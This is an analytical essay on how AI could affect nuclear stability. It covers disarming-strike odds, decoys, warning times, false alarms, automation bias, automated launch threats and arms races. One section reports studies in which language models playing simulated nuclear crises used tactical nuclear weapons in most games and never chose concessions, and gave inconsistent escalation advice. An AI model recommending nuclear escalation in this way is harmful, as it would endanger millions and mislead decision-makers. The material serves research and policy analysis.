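To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 60, an attacker would need about a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each one. For the 155 or so mobile launchers that China may have, the figure is 99.93 per cent, and the attacker would still have to deal with the silos and submarines.

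Even 95 per cent would be hard to achieve, because the attacker has to find the launcher, tell it apart from decoys, keep track of it, send a missile that works and land a warhead close enough. If each of these five steps works 99 per cent of the time, the overall figure is 95 per cent. To reach 99.8 per cent, each step would have to work about 99.96 per cent of the time. Firing extra missiles would help if some fail, but not if they are all aimed at the wrong place. If each missile works 80 per cent of the time, firing four gives a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one will work.

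Missile defence and attacks on command networks could make up for some of the misses. If defences stopped 80 per cent of the surviving missiles, the chance that none got through would rise from 5 per cent to 55 per cent. If half of the surviving crews also never received an order to fire, it would rise to 74 per cent. These estimates treat each missile as one target. If each missile released five warheads and the defence had an 80 per cent chance of stopping each one, it would stop all five about a third of the time. With missile defence alone, the chance that nothing got through would be about 13 per cent.

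### When one mistake saves many launchers

So far, the calculation has assumed that one launcher's escape doesn't make another's more likely. But many crews would use the same camouflage, and the attacker would search for them all with the same software. A decoy that fooled the software in one province would probably fool it in the next.

Suppose the attacker has a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each launcher if the enemy has no surprises, but there is a 10 per cent chance that the enemy has been saving a decoy that fools every sensor. If it has, the attacker's chance of destroying each launcher falls to 50 per cent. The average chance per launcher is still about 95 per cent, and the average number of survivors is still about three. But the attacker now has roughly an 80 per cent chance of destroying all 60 launchers, and a 10 per cent chance that about 30 survive.

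Shared errors therefore make a complete success more likely than the simple calculation suggests, but they also make a disaster far more likely, because the chance of 30 survivors would be practically zero if errors were independent. Adding sensors wouldn't help if the decoy fooled all of them. The attacker also can't work out the 10 per cent from its tracking data, because that figure is a guess about an enemy secret.

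Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argues that states could use AI to design better deception, which would offset improvements in surveillance. By Fearon's account, Geist also argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, even with quantum computers, and that defenders can make the problem harder by adding decoys.

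Winter-Levy isn't sure he would make so strong a claim. A problem can be intractable in general and still have good approximate solutions in the cases that matter, and AI is often good at finding them. But an approximate solution is more likely to give an attacker 95 per cent than 99.8 per cent.

Deception deters an attack only if the attacker knows the defender uses it, but displaying decoys would teach the attacker to recognise them. The defender's best policy is probably to announce that it uses decoys and keep the details secret.

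### Could a large lead in AI be enough?

Pimpale thinks cost is the main reason a disarming strike has been out of reach. He expects that by the mid-2030s, AI could do most aerospace design and engineering and cut costs tenfold. The leading country could then build surveillance satellites, interceptors and more accurate missiles at the same time. In his view, the most feasible attack would come without warning in peacetime, when most of the target's weapons are at known bases and only a few submarines are at sea. Very accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which he thinks might reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to attack.

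His own figures suggest a smaller saving. At Rocket Lab and Firefly, two American launch companies, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of what they are now. To get a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to make production three to five times cheaper. Pimpale argues that components would become cheaper too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

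At the Congressional Budget Office's prices, 100,000 orbiting interceptors would cost about $9 trillion over 20 years. If costs fell by 90%, the bill would be about $46 billion a year, which the United States could afford. If they fell by only half to two-thirds, it would be $150 billion to $230 billion a year.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who also made their case in *Foreign Affairs*, think the outcome depends on whether the leading country can turn AI progress into military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. They expect rivals to keep up usually, since many countermeasures, such as hanging netting over roads, are cheap and don't require advanced AI. Rivals would also see a giant satellite network being launched. Fearon adds that a threatened state could hide nuclear weapons on the seabed, and reports a colleague's suggestion that Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal.

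*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a Substack essay, takes a position between the two sides. It argues that nuclear weapons give a threatened state time, but that the time is useful only if the state has its own AI industry. On this view, China could probably use the time to protect its deterrent, while Russia would eventually fall too far behind.

Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI. He also estimates that an attacker would need two to five years to prepare, so it would have to build a larger lead and keep it while its rival could see what it was doing. That would be difficult against China, though less so against Russia or North Korea.

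An advantage in software would be harder to see. Winter-Levy warns that if AI suddenly allowed American analysts to learn much more from the data they already collect, other countries might not find out. The United States could then get much better at finding launchers before China saw any reason to change how it hid them. Better tracking wouldn't provide the interceptors needed to stop the missiles that survived a first strike, so it would help more with limiting damage than with a complete disarming strike.

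### When partial success is tempting

Analysts disagree about whether a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of an enemy's force would be worth anything. Winter-Levy says most academics think that even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons would do so much damage that destroying the rest would make little difference. American governments, by contrast, have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20.

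Which view seems right may depend on how likely a leader thinks an enemy attack is, as with the threshold for striking first. A strike that would probably leave three of the enemy's 60 missiles intact makes no sense in a quiet year, but it might tempt a president convinced that all 60 were about to launch. Fearon also thinks the main danger is mutual fear in a crisis, and that a planned first strike is unlikely.

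Timing offers some protection against a disarming strike, because by the time a president was frightened enough to consider one, the enemy would probably have sent many of its launchers into hiding.

### Would leaders believe the AI?

Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 per cent certainty. A controllable AI would report its findings honestly, but China may still have deceived it.

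A good track record could make that risk easy to forget. Suppose the system spends years predicting where launchers will be, and satellite photographs confirm each prediction. After about 1,500 correct predictions in a row, a statistician could say with 95 per cent confidence that the system is right at least 99.8 per cent of the time. Routine tracking could easily provide that many tests, but they would all be of launchers behaving as they do in peacetime, without the decoys that the enemy is saving for a war.

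Nobody could test the whole attack even once. AI could run more detailed simulations, but Fearon points out that it would be very hard to tell whether their forecasts were better or just misleading.

An honest AI adviser would explain this to the president. It might estimate a 99.8 per cent chance of destroying each launcher and add that this assumes there are no unknown decoys. Such a caveat could restrain a president more than advice from people who are reluctant to admit what they don't know. But officials who favoured an attack could ask only about known countermeasures and leave the caveat out of the briefing. Trustworthy AI would probably make leaders somewhat more willing to believe that a strike would work.

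Leaders might still refuse to attack. Winter-Levy points out that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949. American leaders didn't think the public would tolerate such an attack, and they didn't want to start another war or look like the aggressor.

This is weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem. The United States had only about a dozen atomic bombs in 1947, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by invading Western Europe, so American leaders may have held back partly because they didn't expect to win quickly. They had also used atomic bombs in 1945 against Japan, which had none. The 1950s are a better test in one respect. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons by then, and Pimpale thinks the United States briefly came close to being able to disarm it, but didn't attack. Neither period shows what a president would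 do if a trusted system predicted 95 per cent success and a Soviet attack seemed hours away.

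## Warning, automation and the time leaders have to decide

A president could take weeks to decide on a first strike, but has only minutes to respond to a warning that enemy missiles are in the air, and that warning may be false. AI could help by confirming or dismissing such warnings sooner. But if it also makes nuclear forces easier to destroy, it gives the countries that have them a reason to launch before they are sure a warning is real.

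### From launch to decision

A missile launched from Russian territory takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the American coast could take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. In that time, satellites and radars must detect the missile, officers must judge whether the signal is real, and the military must get the president and senior advisers onto a secure call. The commander of US nuclear forces then sets out the options. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) reports that this briefing may last only 30 seconds.

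If the president decides to fire, the remaining steps are quick. Blair estimates that confirming the president's identity takes a few seconds, sending the order takes a couple of minutes, and the silo crews' checklist takes a little over one minute. The missiles then have to climb away before the enemy's warheads arrive. A 1975 RAND report, among the declassified documents from the National Security Archive (2019), put the time from the president's decision until the silo missiles reached high altitude at about seven minutes.

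Blair expects the president to have six minutes or less to decide in some situations. The table shows how much time would remain for everything else if the decision took six minutes.

| | Missile from Russian territory | Missile from a nearby submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Sending the order, launching and climbing | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |
| President's decision | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
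| Left for detection, assessment and briefing | 17 minutes | 2 minutes |

A missile from a nearby submarine might leave the president no time for a considered decision, because two minutes is unlikely to be enough. For missiles from Russia, which would take about half an hour to arrive, the Congressional Research Service cites analysts who say the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes at best, because working out whether the attack is real takes up so much of the half-hour.

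Launch on warning means firing in retaliation after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Its main purpose is to use silo missiles before the enemy destroys them. It can't stop the incoming warheads. The United States could wait and still retaliate, since most of its missile warheads are on submarines, and those at sea would probably survive. Russia keeps a larger share of its warheads on land, so it could lose more of its force by waiting.

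But submarines still need an order to fire, and the attack might kill the president or cut communications. The Congressional Research Service considers damage to the command system a more important reason for haste than the loss of weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026), a report for the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fire on warning, after the first explosions, or once the attack was over.

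Defenders of launch on warning say the option strengthens deterrence without obliging a president to use it. Blair thinks that in practice it nearly does oblige them. He quotes Lee Butler, a former commander of US nuclear forces, who said the procedures pushed the president "invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Officials in the Carter administration had a similar worry. According to one critique from the time, a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes, but policy shouldn't require it.

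### Minutes gained and days lost

AI could speed up the assessment of a possible attack. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to identify likely missiles from their speed, shape and altitude. Other software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor. Hays thinks clearer warning data could leave time for longer discussions among more people.

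If AI cut the 17 minutes in the table to 12, the president would have 11 minutes to decide instead of six. For a missile launched from a nearby submarine, it could save at most two minutes. Some delays also have nothing to do with computing. Depp and Scharre (2024) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* that the United States confirms a possible attack with two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground-based radars. A radar can't detect a missile that is still below its horizon, however good the software.

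Any time saved might not give the president longer to decide. Barack Obama told the Pentagon to rely less on launch on warning and to find ways to lengthen decision time. But Bruce Blair found that nuclear exercises still put the president under the same pressure to authorise retaliation quickly.

AI can also shorten the time leaders have to decide by making them doubt that their weapons would survive an attack. Suppose China has 60 hidden launchers and expects 30 to survive an American attack. Its leaders could wait for the attack to end, find out what had happened, and retaliate days later. Now suppose they come to believe that American AI could track the launchers well enough to leave only three. If they fired on warning, they could use all 60, but they would have to keep the missiles armed and decide before the American warheads landed. They would lose days of decision time, and faster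 analysis could restore only minutes of it.

The United States also considered firing on warning. In a 1968 history, Strategic Air Command, which then controlled American bombers and silo missiles, suggested that this was the best military response to Soviet submarine missiles that could hit the silos before the missiles inside them launched.

### How much to believe an alarm

Suppose a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of days without an attack, or about once every three years. How seriously leaders should take an alarm depends on how likely an attack was beforehand.

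In peacetime, the chance of an attack on any given day might be one in a million. Over a million such days, there would be about one real attack and 1,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the chance of attack might be one in 1,000 each day. Over 1,000 such days, there would be about one real attack and one false alarm, so the odds would be about even. The general formula is

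P(attack, given an alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)),

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate, and p is the chance of attack before the alarm. The table shows what would happen if AI cut false alarms a hundredfold without missing more attacks.

| Chance of attack that day | Alarm is real, with 0.1% false alarms | Alarm is real, with 0.001% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99% |
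| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 9% |

This would be a large improvement, but it wouldn't protect leaders who misjudged the crisis. Suppose they put the chance of attack at one in 1,000 when it was really one in a million. With the better system, they would be 99 per cent sure that an alarm was real, but ten out of eleven alarms would be false. They would still be safer overall, because they would face far fewer alarms.

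Requiring two sensors to agree can help even more. If each has the original 0.1 per cent false-alarm rate and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on one day in a million. A joint alarm in peacetime then has about a 50 per cent chance of being real. But if a tenth of the false alarms from one sensor also appear on the other, that chance drops to about 1 per cent.

Depp and Scharre suggest a similar check for software, using two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. Agreement between the systems would be weaker evidence if both had learned what an attack looks like from similar simulations. That could easily happen because, as AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* points out, there is no data from a real nuclear war to train them on.

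### The alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning equipment reported that several American intercontinental missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, didn't believe it. According to Depp and Scharre, he thought there were suspiciously few missiles, and the ground radars hadn't detected any. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) write in *Delegating Destruction* that he decided not to report the warning up the chain of command. They think Soviet leaders might have retaliated at once if he had.

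Some invented figures illustrate how much his two reasons could lower the estimated chance of a real attack. Suppose the alarm alone put that chance at 50 per cent, as in the crisis example. If only one real attack in 100 would start with so few missiles, but half of all malfunctions would show so few, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. If the radars would by then have detected 95 per cent of real attacks, the fact that they detected nothing lowers it to about 0.1 per cent.

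Both of Petrov's checks were simple, and a designer could build them into a warning system. This weakens Depp and Scharre's argument that a machine probably would not have done as well because AI often lacks the understanding of context he used. But the next false alarm may need a check that no designer has thought of. A controllable AI would also follow its orders about what to report, so if frightened commanders had told it to report every possible launch, it would have reported the one Petrov saw.

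Petrov's first check could also have missed a real attack. An attack meant to kill the Soviet leadership might have begun with a few missiles, and an enemy who knew that Soviet officers dismissed small launches would have had a reason to start with one.

Blair writes that even the most serious American false alarms of the Cold War never reached the president. In 1979, for example, a training tape set off a false warning at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for attacks. Officers held a first conference to assess it but didn't go on to the next stage, a missile attack conference. In the decade or so before 2018, reports of ambiguous launches reached presidents several times, partly because there were more launches to assess. Officials had also begun starting the process earlier, when they were less certain, to give the president more time. AI that quickly identified harmless launches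 would ease that trade-off.

### Trusting the machine too much

Officers who have seen a warning system work correctly for years may stop questioning it. This automation bias is the main objection to the idea that AI would steady nuclear decisions, because the next officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, for automation bias. Each cadet looked at ten pictures of aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and decided whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most cases an AI or a human analyst then offered a second opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in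 2022.

On the easier pictures, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9 per cent, counting trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, after adjusting for factors such as age and practice scores. Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. But the sample sizes suggest that this figure includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI, so it probably exaggerates their distrust.

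The results are encouraging about military training, but identifying aircraft in a survey is very different from assessing a nuclear attack. The cadets also hadn't worked with the AI long enough to get used to its being right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more of these errors when automation was consistently very accurate, as an excellent warning system would be.

People can also trust machines too little. In 1988, the combat system on the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Operators can also make mistakes because they don't fully understand the highly automated system they are supervising. This led American Patriot air defence batteries to shoot down two friendly aircraft in the Iraq war in 2003.

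Whether automation bias would cancel the benefits of better warning depends on how much better the warning is. Suppose officers now catch 95 per cent of false alarms before they reach the president. If AI produced a tenth as many false alarms, but officers came to trust it and caught only half of them, just as many would get through as before. If AI produced a hundredth as many, fewer would get through even if officers caught none. This assumes that nobody causes false alarms on purpose, but an enemy or a third party that learned how to fool the AI could cause one at the worst possible moment.

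Militaries can reduce the problem by changing how their AI systems present results. Depp and Scharre give the example of an AI that detects a missile being fueled. An analyst who reads "fueling" may look for more information, while one who reads "preparing to launch" may accept a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support.

A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) suggests that AI in nuclear command could be destabilising at first but less so once people understand how to use it. Learning from experience is harder with nuclear warning than with most technologies, because crews get plenty of practice with test launches but none with real attacks.

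### Obedient machines that escalate

In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading systems wiped about a trillion dollars off the stock market in minutes. Horowitz and Schwartz use the crash as a warning that machines can act too quickly for people to notice a mistake and correct it. The market recovered, but a bombed city could not recover in the same way. Horowitz had already written about autonomous weapons and stability in a 2019 article called "When Speed Kills".

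Two sides' weapons could interact like this even if every weapon did what it was programmed to do. Suppose American drones are programmed to jam any radar that locks on to them, Chinese missile batteries to fire at the source of any jamming, and American ships to strike any battery that fires. If each response takes ten seconds, a radar lock leads to an American strike on Chinese territory within half a minute, even though neither side's commanders knew the other's rules or wanted this result.

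Commanders could order a controllable AI to stop and ask permission before firing on enemy territory, and it would obey. But a side that waits five minutes for permission might lose its drones, and it can't check whether the enemy's software has a similar rule.

Speed in conventional war can threaten nuclear forces more directly. Kahn and colleagues describe how 20 people in an American army corps used the Maven Smart System, a targeting tool that grew out of Project Maven, to match the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

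Suppose that in a war over Taiwan, one target in 50 turns out to matter to China's nuclear forces, perhaps because a radar or command post serves both nuclear and conventional missiles. If the United States hits 20 targets a day, it hits one of these every two or three days. If AI lets it hit 1,000 a day, it hits 20 of these a day. American commanders may not intend to attack China's nuclear weapons, but Chinese leaders would have a few hours to decide whether the United States was trying to disarm them.

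A controllable AI would follow a list of places not to hit. But commanders could list only the nuclear sites they knew about, and China has good reason to keep some of its sites secret.

Conventional war is also where AI is spreading fastest. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026), published in June, revisits the pair's 2024 argument and finds that nuclear uses of AI were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear launches aren't enough, because AI may speed up a crisis until leaders have to rely on it to keep up.

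### Putting the launch on automatic

The Soviet dead hand system was built to retaliate even if the country's leaders were dead. It used radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to a fairly junior officer in a protected bunker. Depp and Scharre explain that the system was partly meant to give Soviet leaders more time to see whether an alarm was real, since retaliation would follow even if they died. But it also increased the risk that an accident would lead to a nuclear launch.

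Automation could also serve an aggressor. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal, but automating the launch could make it more credible because no person would have to decide to go through with it. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea in three survey experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin had threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO attacked his forces there with missiles or aircraft. In one version humans kept control of the launch, and in the other an AI system would launch automatically if it detected a NATO attack. The second version added that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

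| Participants | Effect of automation on the estimated chance of nuclear use | Effect on support for defying the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Up 12.3 percentage points | Down |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Up | No significant change |
| 117 Members of Parliament, 2024 | None (about 39% in both cases) | Down about 9 percentage points |

In the first study, the share of people strongly opposed to defying Putin rose from 10.9 per cent to 20 per cent when the threat was automated. The second study used milder wording and dropped the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

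Oddly, the MPs were less willing to defy an automated threat, even though they didn't think it was more likely to lead to nuclear use. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it would be easier to justify backing down from a machine. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) later summarised the experiments as showing that automation made the threats more credible. That is true of the public but not of the MPs, whose views are probably closer to those of the people who would decide.

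A real government would find such a threat harder to make than the experiment implies. Participants knew that the system was on, but a real opponent would have to work out whether Putin was bluffing. The threat is also weaker if the AI reliably obeys its commanders, because NATO knows that Putin can switch it off at the last moment.

### Language models in simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the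 opponent couldn't tell that it was accidental.

Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated less extreme choices, though one of those choices was already an expanded nuclear campaign. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

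Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to use tactical nuclear weapons, which it did in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The deadlines were numbers of turns and didn't require the model to think any faster, so this isn't evidence about decisions under time pressure. Games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

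Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and simpler test in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight American and Chinese models to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They changed which country the model was advising and added sentences about threats to that country's survival, which produced 9,514 prompts. They gave each model every prompt five times.

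In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of their answers. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model recommended use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The average rate was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in strategy. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers.

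The two studies seem to disagree about how readily models use nuclear weapons. Part of the difference comes from the length of Payne's games, which averaged about 16 turns. A model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so in just over a quarter of 16-turn games. Payne's figures are still well above that, so the rest of the difference probably comes from how the studies were designed. His models were playing to win against an opponent that kept escalating, whereas models in the benchmark gave one recommendation at a time.

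Neither study shows what a human leader would do with AI advice. Payne's models made the decisions themselves, and Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their models' answers. Leaders can ask for more information, consult allies or ignore the advice, and they fear for their own lives and families. To measure how AI affects leaders' decisions, researchers would have to put experienced officials through the same simulated crisis with and without AI advice, preferably with a time limit.

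The studies do show what kind of advice might reach a leader. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run and restraint in the next, an aide who asks it once may present a chance result as the model's settled advice. An aide who already favours a threat can keep asking until the model recommends one.

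## Arms build-ups and preventive attack when a rival pulls ahead

A government that expects to lose its deterrent in ten years has much longer to act than a leader facing a missile warning, who has minutes. It can build more weapons, or attack while it still has a chance of winning. Governments have usually chosen to build more weapons. No nuclear power has yet started a preventive war against another, largely because the victim could retaliate, but AI could weaken that restraint for a country with a large lead.

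### The security dilemma

When a country arms to protect itself, its neighbours may feel less safe and arm in turn, which can leave everyone worse off. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account of this security dilemma in a 1978 article. He argued that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending, and when offensive weapons look the same as defensive ones. In his view, secure retaliatory forces eased the problem between the superpowers. A submarine missile that could destroy cities but not missile silos protected its owner without making a disarming strike possible.

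AI tracking would worsen both of Jervis's conditions. It helps the side that attacks first, and satellites that find missile launchers also find tanks and supply convoys, so China can't tell what the United States wants them for. The software is even harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues note that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. Political scientist Sarah Kreps adds, in a collection with colleagues, that developers' most important advances are in datasets, private code and computing clusters, which outsiders struggle to assess.

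Many of these advances come from companies, but a rival may not distinguish them from advances by the state. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, cite research on how Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go. The Chinese researchers consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. A commercial advance in image recognition might therefore prompt a military response, even if no American commander had asked for the advance.

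### Preparing for the worst forecast

A government may start building more missiles before it has proof that a rival can track the ones it has. Software can improve within months, while silos and submarines take years to build, so a country that waits for proof may respond too late.

Suppose China wants at least 30 mobile launchers to survive an American attack. The number it needs is 30 divided by the share it expects to survive.

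| Share expected to survive | Launchers needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 |
| 25% | 120 |
| 10% | 300 |
| 5% | 600 |

If China needs 30 launchers to survive an American attack and expects half to survive, 60 are enough. But Chinese planners might see a one-in-five chance that American tracking will cut survival to 10 per cent within a decade. If they can't accept that risk, they need 300 launchers, even though they believe the tracking will probably never work that well.

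If it doesn't, about 150 launchers would survive an attack, five times as many as China wanted. American planners, who can't see the reasoning behind the build-up, might conclude that China wants to threaten its neighbours. They would also have 240 more launchers to target, which would take 1,920 to 3,840 warheads at the 8 to 16 per launcher that Li's method gives for a 14-minute missile flight. Better tracking would probably be cheaper, so China's precaution would give the United States another reason to develop the tracking that China feared.

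### The choice of response

A worried government can add warheads or launchers, keep its forces on higher alert, or develop new ways to deliver a bomb.

| Response | How it helps retaliation | Why it may alarm a rival |
|---|---|---|
| More warheads on each missile | Each surviving missile does more damage | One missile can destroy several silos if it fires first |
| More launchers | The attacker has to find more of them | The rival needs more warheads or better tracking |
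| Higher alert | Missiles can leave before the attack lands | It looks like preparation for a strike and leaves less time to check false alarms |
| New delivery systems | Some can get around missile defences | Fast ones could also be useful in a surprise attack |

Adding warheads to missiles and raising alert levels are the quickest options, because the missiles already exist. They can also do the most harm in a crisis. A silo missile with five warheads is a tempting target, since an attacker could destroy all five with one or two of its own warheads.

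New delivery systems vary greatly in how well they suit a surprise attack. Even at 100 knots, Russia's Poseidon torpedo would take about 30 hours to travel 5,500 kilometres, so it would be useless for one against silos. A hypersonic missile aimed at a command post could be well suited.

### China's silos and Russia's new weapons

In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, a hypersonic glider and Poseidon. He said they were a response to the United States leaving the ABM Treaty and building missile defences. Fearon accepts this as part of the explanation for Poseidon. Prestige and pressure from Russia's arms industry may also have played a part, but that is an inference.

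Putin's reason makes most sense as a worry about future American defences. American defences could not have stopped a large Russian attack in 2018, and they still can't. Russia was preparing for defences that might one day stop such an attack, or stop the few missiles it had left after an American first strike.

China's stated policy is never to use nuclear weapons first and to keep its forces at the minimum level its security requires. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute nevertheless estimated that China's stockpile grew from 320 warheads in January 2020 to 620 in January 2026. China has said little in public about the purpose of its new silos, so the second-strike motive that Kristensen and Korda attribute to it is an inference.

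The silos would be reasonable insurance against better tracking of missile trucks, because even an attacker that could find every truck would have to aim at least one warhead at each of the 320 or more silos. But the silos would also suit a government that wanted prestige, or more leverage in a war over Taiwan, and which motive mattered most can't be determined from satellite photographs. Because the silos are easy to find, China may plan to launch the missiles in them on warning of an attack, which would leave its leaders only minutes to decide whether to fire.

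AI probably wasn't the main cause of either build-up. Putin gave his speech in 2018 and outside researchers found China's silo fields in 2021, both before most of the recent progress in AI. The evidence better supports the conclusion that both governments respond to possible future threats to their deterrents, and that AI tracking would be another such threat.

### Why a rising power's promises may fail

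A government that doubts it can keep up might consider preventive war. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), Fearon asked why states fight when they could agree on the likely outcome and avoid the losses from fighting. One of his answers was that a state growing in power can't credibly promise to keep today's bargain once it is stronger. Robert Powell developed this argument in a 2006 article, which Patell and Guest cite as the classic example of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

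A simple model shows how this works. The United States and China divide something worth 1 a year, such as influence in the western Pacific. China expects American AI to weaken its military position from next year. Its choice depends on four numbers:

- p1 is China's chance of winning a war this year.
- p2 is its chance of winning a war next year or later.
- c is the cost of war to China, spread out as a yearly loss.
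- d is how much China values next year's benefits compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, receiving 1 every year is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total.

The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, so for China

Fighting now = (p1 − c)/(1 − d)

Waiting = at most 1 + d × max(0, p2 − c)/(1 − d)

The 1 in the second formula is the entire prize, which is the most the United States can offer this year. From next year, the United States only has to offer China what China could get by fighting, which is p2 − c per year. If that amount is negative, the United States doesn't have to offer anything.

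Suppose p1 is 0.5, p2 is 0.3, c is 0.2 and d is 0.9. Fighting now is worth 3 to China and waiting is worth at most 1.9, so China attacks. Both countries would do better if the United States gave China 0.4 every year. That deal would be worth 4 to China and 6 to the United States, whereas war would be worth 3 to each if their costs were the same. But next year the United States could cut China's share to 0.1, and China would have no better option than to accept.

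Now suppose war would reduce China's payoff by 0.6 a year because the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fighting is worth −1 and waiting is worth up to 1, so China waits. With the other numbers unchanged, fighting is better only if this yearly reduction, c, is below 0.4.

This result depends on the assumption that China's worst payoff from waiting is zero. Patell and Guest consider a worse outcome, "trampling", in which the United States uses AI to threaten a rival country's survival. They think governments might risk nuclear war to prevent it. Suppose Chinese leaders rate each year of American domination at −0.8, whether it follows a lost war or comes from waiting. Even with c at 0.6, fighting is then worth −5 and waiting −6.2.

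But they would have to be very sure that waiting would let the rival dominate them. If waiting leads to domination with probability t, and otherwise to a yearly payoff of zero, then waiting is worth 1 − 7.2t, and fighting is better only if t is above about 83 per cent.

### Why control makes a lead more threatening

AI that reliably obeys its commanders is a more certain threat to their rivals than AI that might fail. Suppose c is 0.2 again, but Chinese leaders think American military AI has only a one-in-three chance of working as intended. If the AI fails, China's chance of winning stays at 0.5. The average p2 is then 0.43, and waiting is worth up to about 3.1, slightly more than fighting. If Chinese leaders learn that the Americans have solved the control problem, the value of waiting falls back to 1.9, which is less than fighting is worth.

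Being able to control AI also makes racing more attractive to both sides. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose a normal or an accelerated programme to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Countries are more likely to accelerate when the benefit of developing AGI first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are larger, countries may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. Those risks include uncontrolled AI as well as great-power war, so better control would remove one reason to hold back.

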